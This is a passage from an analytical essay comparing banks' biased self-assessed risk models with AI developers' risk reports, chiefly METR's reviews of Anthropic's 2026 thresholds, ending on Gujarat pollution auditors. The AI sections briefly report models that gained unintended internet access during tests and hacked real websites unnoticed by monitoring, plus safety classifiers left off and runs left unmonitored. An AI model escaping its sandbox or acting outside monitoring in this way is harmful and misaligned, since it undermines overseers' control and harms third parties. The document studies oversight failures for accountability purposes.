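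In 2004 the Committee extended the idea to loans. A bank could now estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much it would lose if that happened, and a formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement.

### Choosing among honest methods

An estimate can favour a company without anybody telling a lie. Suppose a trading unit has a VaR limit of $100 million, and its true VaR, which nobody can observe, is exactly $100 million. Its analysts know five defensible methods, which differ perhaps in how far back they look or how they treat rare events. The methods' errors are independent, and each method has an even chance of giving a figure below the limit. The chance that all five come out above it is 1 in 32, so the chance that at least one falls below it is

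1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32 ≈ 97%

The unit can adopt that method and report that it is within its limit. A colleague who checks the method will find nothing wrong with it, since the only problem is why the unit chose it.

The same freedom helps a unit that is over its limit appear to be within it. Suppose the limit is $100 million, the true VaR is $110 million, and the five methods' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. A single method chosen in advance would give a figure below the limit 16% of the time, but the lowest of the five would be below it 58% of the time. If the unit had to report the median of its five results, that figure would be below the limit only 3% of the time.

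Real methods share data and assumptions, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. That reduces the advantage of having a choice, but not by much. If the errors of any two methods had a correlation of 0.5, the 97% in the first example would fall to 83%.

Even if the analysts don't run all five methods, a manager who sends back high estimates for another look and accepts low ones will get much the same result, perhaps without noticing. AI developers have similar freedom in deciding how to prompt a model, how many attempts to give it, and which expert's reading of an ambiguous result to follow.

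### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase changed its method of estimating risk while it was breaching a risk limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in a March 2013 report. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Rival traders nicknamed one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

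In January 2012 the office's VaR rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank's VaR over the bank's limit too. At the end of the month the bank's model reviewers approved a new VaR model for the office, and its VaR fell from about $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach, though the traders had not reduced the portfolio and went on to add to it.

The bank's staff thought the old model overstated the risk, and they had begun work on its replacement well before the breach. But the office was also under pressure to reduce its capital requirement. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff ran the new model on spreadsheets, copying in data by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated volatility. An honest mistake of this kind could just as easily have raised the estimate. But if VaR had unexpectedly doubled during a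 breach, somebody would probably have looked for the mistake. There was less reason to question a VaR that had halved, since it ended the breach and helped reduce the capital requirement.

Early in 2012, a different model, which regulators required for such portfolios, gave a much higher estimate of the risk, with a potential loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A senior risk officer in the office dismissed the result. In May the bank went back to the old VaR model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million first reported to $129 million.

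The traders biased the valuations of their positions as well as the risk estimates. Dealers in these contracts quote a price to buy and a higher price to sell, and the office had normally valued its positions near the midpoint. As losses grew, the traders moved their valuations towards whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller. By mid-March, one of their own spreadsheets showed that this had reduced the reported losses by $432 million compared with midpoint prices. The office's internal checkers tested whether each price fell within a permitted range, and they approved the valuations. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

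The checkers had much the same difficulty as an auditor who must accept any reasonable gas price, but they could have looked at all the marks together. If honest errors fall on either side of the midpoint equally often, the chance that 20 independent marks all err in the trader's favour is about one in a million. Such a pattern would have been strong evidence of bias, even if no single price was clearly wrong.

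The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion. American prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017. The case is famous because it ended so badly, and nobody investigates model changes that turn out well. So studies of many banks over many years are better evidence of how often banks' risk estimates favoured the banks.

### Exceptions at large trading banks

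Begley and colleagues collected the VaR figures of some of the largest American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013, and the number of days, called *exceptions*, on which each bank's trading losses exceeded its VaR. The main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. If a bank reports its 1-in-100 VaR accurately, a quarter of 63 trading days should produce 0.63 exceptions on average. This should hold however much capital a bank has, and for both cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a higher VaR.

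Banks had more exceptions when they had less equity, the money their owners have at stake. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 across the whole sample. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, so a bank's consistently poor modelling or a general market crash can't explain the result.

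A weak bank has a reason to understate its risk because the penalty comes later, if at all. Under the Basel rules, a bank with too many exceptions over a year must hold more capital, with the multiple of its VaR rising from 3 to as much as 4. By then the bank may be able to raise money more cheaply, so a bank that is short of capital today may well risk the penalty. An AI developer that is running out of money or falling behind a rival could face a similar temptation to report a low risk now and deal with the consequences after the release.

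The obvious alternative explanation is that the crisis surprised some banks more than others, and that the banks with the worst models also lost the most capital. This is worth taking seriously because between 80% and 90% of exceptions came from the three crisis years. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

Begley and colleagues use a detail of the penalty rules to test whether incentives, rather than just poor models, explain banks' exceptions. Supervisors put a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year in a green zone and one with five to nine in a yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier. A bank just inside the green zone has a strong reason to report a high VaR, to avoid another exception. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone has less reason to, because it has already incurred much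 of the penalty. The quality of a bank's model presumably doesn't change much between its fourth and fifth exception, yet banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just inside the green zone.

Some of that gap may come from turbulence, since bad days cluster and a bank with five recent exceptions may be in the middle of a bad spell, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain that way. Reported VaR should also rise after volatile markets, and it rose less at banks with little capital, which suggests that they used their freedom in choosing volatility assumptions to report less risk.

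By contrast, banks overstated their risk in the calm years of 2002–2006. They had about a seventh of the exceptions that an accurate VaR would have produced, perhaps because they wanted to avoid scrutiny from supervisors or because their models were slow to adjust to quieter markets. Banks understated their risk mainly when they were short of capital, and the effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when a regulator most needs accurate estimates.

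### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans take years to default, so researchers can't quickly check a bank's risk estimates against outcomes. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. The banks in a syndicate are all estimating the same probability that the borrower will default.

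Honest lenders might disagree about how likely a borrower is to default, but their disagreements should not depend on their own finances. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so habitual optimism at some banks can't be the whole explanation. The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a lower estimate saves more capital or outsiders would find the estimate harder to challenge. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, they put the difference in estimated default probability across a whole portfolio at up to one percentage point, or one more expected default per 100 borrowers.

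Low-capital banks' risk estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on their loans. Lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more, so an estimate based on everything the lender knows should roughly follow the interest rate. These banks' estimates were too low and also reflected less of what the banks knew.

The design only compares the lenders in a syndicate with one another, so it can't establish which bank was right or reveal a bias they all share. If every bank in a syndicate had lowered its estimate by half a percentage point, Plosser and Santos would not have detected it.

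### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, could look for that kind of shared bias because they had records of individual German loans and their outcomes. German banks adopted the model-based rules in stages, so during the transition they used their own models to set capital requirements for some loans while others still had the standard charge. This let the researchers compare loans in the two systems under the same economic conditions.

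In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. With an error of this size, a bank that expected 200 defaults among 10,000 loans would see 250 to 300. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, but carried significantly lower capital charges.

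The shortfall alone might be bad luck, because Germany introduced the model-based rules in 2007, just before a deep recession, and an honest forecaster would have missed many of the defaults that followed. The comparison with loans under the standard charge is stronger evidence, because those loans went through the same recession. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they rated with their own models, so some of their staff apparently knew that these borrowers were riskier, even though the figures the banks gave their regulator showed less risk.

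Behn and colleagues also found that banks under-reported risk more when they had more to gain. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones, many of which couldn't justify the cost of building models and so stayed on the standard charge.

None of these researchers could observe bankers' intentions, and their results could have other explanations, which differ from study to study. Crisis surprises might account for some of the trading exceptions, but they can't explain why two banks' ratings of the same borrower in the same quarter varied with the banks' own capital. It seems much more likely that the banks lowered their risk estimates when they needed capital, or at least chose their methods with the result in mind. The amounts were usually modest. A percentage point on a default rate is far less extreme than Enron's treatment of Blockbuster, and could easily pass for a reasonable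 difference of opinion.

### Independent validation

Banks already employ people to challenge their models. Under American supervisory guidance from April 2011, staff who had not built a model were supposed to check it before the bank relied on it. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new VaR model nine months after that guidance was issued.

The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed and two other regulators published on April 17, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides the checking, or *validation*, into three parts:

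1. Validators assess whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense, sometimes by comparing it with other models.
2. They compare its output with what actually happened.
3. They keep monitoring it as markets and products change, and may call for an adjustment or a new model.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get the model changed. Without that standing, even a validator who understands the model perfectly can achieve little, because the trading desk can ignore her. Andersen's technical expert Carl Bass similarly achieved little once Enron had asked for his removal.

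Validation is good at catching mistakes such as JPMorgan's faulty formula, provided somebody checks carefully enough. It is less suited to the problem of the five methods, because each would probably pass. A validator would need to know which other methods the analysts had tried and why they had dropped them. The regulators' guidance partly addresses this by describing an inventory that covers models under development as well as those in use, and by suggesting tests of alternative assumptions. It also allows a bank to use a model before validation in cases such as "an urgent business need", which a trading desk over its risk limit will usually think it has. The condition is that the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.

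Banks risk little by departing from the guidance. The regulators write that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will criticise a bank only when poor model management is linked to unsafe practices or breaks a law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. They plan to ask the industry for information about these systems first.

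AI developers could still borrow the method. Google DeepMind or OpenAI could give a separate team the power to block a threshold decision and a list of every test the company ran, including those it left out of its report. But the team would work for the same company, just as the people at JPMorgan who approved the model and those who approved the marks all worked for the bank.

### The output floor

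The other remedy limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. A bank's minimum capital is a percentage of its *risk-weighted assets*, which are its loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an *output floor*, which stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

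Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. The floor raises the figure to €72.5 billion. At a minimum requirement of 8%, the bank must hold €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. If its models had given €80 billion, the floor would have made no difference. A supervisor doesn't have to prove that the €60 billion is wrong or find out why the bank chose its methods. Once the floor applies, the bank saves no capital by choosing methods that produce a lower estimate.

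The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with easier terms for some loans until the end of 2032. Britain is due to start at 60% in January 2027 and also plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

The United States may go further for loans. Its largest banks must already hold at least as much capital as the standard method requires, a floor of 100%. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), regulators proposed in March 2026 to remove internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from things like fraud and failed computer systems). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the standard method would become the default for trading, and that a bank could use its own models only with supervisory approval and only for trading desks where they prove sound enough.

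The plan is one of three linked proposals and replaces a stricter plan from 2023. It was still a proposal when Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed it in mid-June. The comment period ran until June 18, and the final rules are to take effect two calendar quarters after regulators adopt them (Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026)), so they could not have applied in 2026.

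Ending banks' use of their own risk models doesn't necessarily make capital rules stricter. The Fed estimated that the proposals would lower the banks' core capital by a total of $20 billion to $21 billion, before counting some related changes. Its governors approved them six to one, and the dissenter, Michael Barr, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

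Banks object that a floor ignores real differences in risk. Suppose two banks each have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method. One lends to homebuyers with large deposits and steady jobs, and its risk-weighted assets, honestly modelled, are €50 billion. The other has riskier borrowers and a modelled figure of €75 billion. The floor doesn't affect the second bank but makes the first hold 45% more capital than its risk justifies. It may also encourage the first bank to take more risk. If a safe loan and a somewhat riskier one fall into the same standard category, the riskier loan earns more interest but now needs no more capital than the safe one. And if every bank relies on the same standard table, they may all move into the assets whose risk it understates.

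This is a serious objection, and roughly why regulators turned to internal models. But the careful lender's €50 billion is useful to a supervisor only if she can distinguish it from an overly favourable €50 billion at a weaker bank, and the evidence from Germany and from the loan syndicates suggests that she often can't. A floor of 72.5% is a compromise, since a bank with safe loans can still cut its requirement by more than a quarter. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), reviewing the research, prefer simpler rules such as a *leverage ratio*, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe they are. Because a leverage ratio ignores differences in risk, it probably works best as a second limit alongside a risk-based measure.

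A floor is set as a percentage of the result from a standard method, so setting one requires such a method. Bank regulators have a public, though crude, table of risk weights, but no comparable table exists for the danger of an AI model, and training compute is too poor a guide to that danger to serve as a substitute.

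## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' risk estimates

Researchers could check banks' risk estimates against trading losses, loan defaults and other banks' ratings of the same borrower. Nothing similar exists for AI developers' estimates, but a few outsiders have now read the confidential evidence behind some of them. The most complete record is of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February and August 2026 the company judged that it had not reached this threshold, and in November it declared that it had. METR reviewed the two earlier judgments and also measured Anthropic's progress independently.

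### The February staff survey

Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" in its first risk report, published in February. It reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all of its researchers' work. But Anthropic's tests were becoming less useful for showing this. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, and it scored 0.613. The test's designer had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgment.

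The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better software around it, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. According to the risk report, none of the 16 thought so. Staff said that the model couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. But their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity.

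According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, the 16 respondents were not unanimous at first, and five gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

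The form also made a reassuring result more likely. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and staff read in an introductory line that the company would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out. The sample of 16 people was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random from a large staff and all 16 had said no, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

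Anthropic asked only the employees who gave alarming answers what they had meant, so if someone had misread the question and ticked "unlikely" by mistake, nobody would have found out. METR considered the follow-up a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. JPMorgan's faulty VaR formula similarly gave a result that nobody wanted to question.

More broadly, METR disputed the argument that a model poses little risk of this kind if it cannot replace researchers. AI could speed up progress enormously if it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

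METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

METR could be confident about Opus 4.6 partly because its review came out after the model had been in public use for months. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had also built a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

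### From "dramatically accelerate" to a factor of two

In February, Anthropic's threshold applied to AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" of researchers. It covered energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, and did not quantify "dramatically". Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July. By the August report, it had the two parts described earlier: AI that could replace the whole research staff, or AI that had caused "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The latter wording appears in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi.

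Anthropic called the doubling a "potential early warning". It worries most about self-accelerating research that multiplies the effective scale of training by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, even a thousandfold increase would require a little over three times the ordinary pace, so a doubling would fall well short.

The new wording was better in at least one respect, because an outsider can compare a measurement with the number two. The other half of the threshold, replacing the research staff, became harder to meet than the standard in the February survey. Anthropic now tests for it by asking a model to find the root causes of problems its staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably handle. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. The company thinks 85% would indicate a model that could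 take over from its researchers. But Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that substantial numbers of engineers thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, an answer like that would have counted against the company's conclusion.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant attackers, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to put the danger of replacing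 scarce experts first, but worries about ignoring the other ways a model could help.

He has stopped reading such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he wants developers to keep to their thresholds even when that seems foolish, because they wrote them in advance to prevent that kind of rationalisation.

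### The public and private August reports

In its public report on August 14, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

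METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was therefore accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because the estimate was uncertain. If the error in the 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance. Still, a reader of the public report could hardly have guessed that the company considered the question close.

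In a review published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on July 15, the report's cut-off date, posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because a company can cross an early warning threshold long before the danger arrives. However, crossing the threshold triggers additional precautions, so if Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, those precautions were due almost four months before it declared the threshold met.

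### METR's own measurement

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw test results for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

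The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, using the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
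|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including confidential evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst could therefore have defended 1.1 or 2.9, depending on whether they wanted to report a slow or fast pace, much like the trading unit with five methods of estimating VaR.

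The result also depends heavily on the earlier pace. In the example above, if the scores had previously risen by 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the same later rise would give a ratio of only 1.4. Anthropic did have a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may have made the change look bigger. METR suggested that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

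Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise carried on at the old pace. Adding the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace look more likely.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

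In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure of this kind would be a poor measure of the pace of progress. If coding took up half of a research project's time and AI made it 12 times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

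Much of the evidence that AI speeds up AI development comes from tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the speedup may not carry over to more complicated work. News reports tended to omit this caveat. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR relied on more than the benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check all of the reasoning behind them.

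### Whether two times was enough

One test in the threshold is whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR's figure compares the current pace with the past pace instead. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. The actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

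A company could therefore accept METR's estimates and still say it had not observed the required acceleration. But the 80% figure is a guess, and if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubled pace would be enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

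Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing, where a misleading statement can create legal liability. It relied on the word "expect" in its policy and did not concede that any current model had crossed the threshold. By this reasoning, the August judgment could have been correct when it was made. METR's finding that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July makes that less certain but does not contradict it.

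Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied to METR on X that many of its conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reply, as Brinsa quotes it, doesn't address why the public August report left out how close the company thought it was.

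### Eleven months without filters

Reviewers have also examined Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment, which the company raised from "very low" to "low" in August. It cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, listed the review under the heading that METR had questioned the report's methodology.

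After reading the section, Mowshowitz was slightly less confident in the low rating, because he had expected stronger arguments. He agreed that models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities yet. But he questioned Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model, pointing to a test in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He would have leaned toward rating the risk "medium", though he conceded that nobody has strictly defined these categories.

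Anthropic had also overlooked a serious gap in its protection against biological weapons. It uses *classifiers*, separate AI models that detect and block dangerous content in conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted Anthropic to the problem.

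When Anthropic discovered this, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clear misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This seems reasonable, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations.

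The February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" while the classifiers were off. Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms. In August it revised the February rating to "low" and warned that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. No outside reviewer had found the problem. METR's May review did not cover biological weapons, and an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would have found the classifiers working.

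### OpenAI and Google

There is less outside evidence about the other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of *rogue deployment* (AI agents operating inside a company but outside its control) for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered one month, ending on March 16. Four months later, the Hugging Face break-in occurred and OpenAI admitted that it had left some training runs unmonitored. An estimate of how often OpenAI's models misbehaved would have missed any misbehavior in those runs.

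Google's threshold for automated research would be difficult to review in the way METR reviewed Anthropic's, because it doesn't include a number. If METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 at Google, it could not have determined whether this was just below the threshold. Google could have reported "not yet", and no one could have pointed to a discrepancy.

Anthropic is the most closely examined developer partly because it publishes the most. It disclosed the missing filters itself, and it gave METR the private report needed for the comparison with the public one. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by a rival about its own safeguards. A count of known mistakes would therefore make Anthropic look worse than companies that have revealed less, even if those companies have made more mistakes.

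### Bias, uncertainty and poor measurement

Nearly all the mistakes that reviewers found at Anthropic made the risk look lower. The company counted a missing answer as a no, questioned only the staff who had given alarming answers, wrote "not yet" when its private estimate was just below two, and left 50,000 contractors out of its February assessment. If honest mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower the apparent risk, four mistakes would all lower it one time in 16. That figure overstates the case for bias, because two of the four mistakes come from the same survey. METR was also looking for claims that the evidence didn't support, so a report that exaggerated the danger would have attracted less criticism.

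The sentence about the factor of two is the clearest sign of bias, because Anthropic knew the more informative version and published the less informative one. The rewording of the weapons threshold is also consistent with bias, since the company's models may already have met the earlier wording. Neither required anyone to make up a number, and a company that prefers a low estimate can get most of what it wants by choosing which accurate sentence to publish.

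Bias doesn't explain everything Anthropic did, though. It raised its misalignment rating while maintaining that its arguments supported the lower one, which a company determined to understate its risk would not have done. It also published criticisms by its own model, Claude, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The November declaration is weaker evidence of candour because METR's study had come out five days earlier, and it is unclear what Anthropic would have declared without it.

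Much of the disagreement about the acceleration seems to be honest uncertainty. METR had no AI model to launch, yet its defensible estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Its team did not all agree on the overall conclusion. Thomas Kwa of METR published his own model of how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

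The company's view of that share also changed for reasons unrelated to any deadline. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it attributed the recent gains to people. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, gives three reasons: interviews had traced the gains to particular human discoveries, early claims that AI had made large research advances did not hold up, and staff were about four times as productive with AI, which Anthropic thought far too little to double the pace of progress. METR later agreed that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the gains of late 2025.

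Poor measurement accounts for the most serious failures. The survey form couldn't distinguish a negligible chance from one of 49%. The missing filters left no log, and the tests with open internet access went unnoticed until somebody searched for them. Anthropic didn't need a motive to get the answer wrong in any of these cases. Better outside reviewers won't entirely solve this, because they face some of the same problems. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to automated research were also getting harder to measure.

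Poor measurement also makes bias harder to detect. When a test has a clear pass mark, a developer that ignores a bad result has to explain why. Once models reach the maximum score, the developer must rely on staff opinions, trends that depend on the starting date, and words such as "low". The bank researchers could compare many lenders' risk estimates for the same borrower and show that weaker banks gave lower ones. Nobody can yet do that for AI developers, because METR has not published a study like its one of Anthropic's research for any other company.

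## Whether it matters who picks, pays and can censor the auditor

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer, agreed what METR could see and removed material from what METR published. METR still criticised the company, so a reviewer in that position can be honest. But Andersen was also working for Enron when it approved Enron's accounts. The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from western India, where researchers changed the arrangements for about half of a group of factories, chosen at random, and then took their own measurements to check the audits.

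### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit, or cut off its water and electricity.

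As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all regarded the audits as unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements. An audit firm known for leniency attracted customers, and if it knew in advance what it would report, it could also save the cost of the laboratory.

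Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the system for 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The new rules covered the audits for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
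4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each factory had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit. If those chances were independent, an auditor who invented the figures at ten factories had an 89% chance of having at least one of them revisited (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

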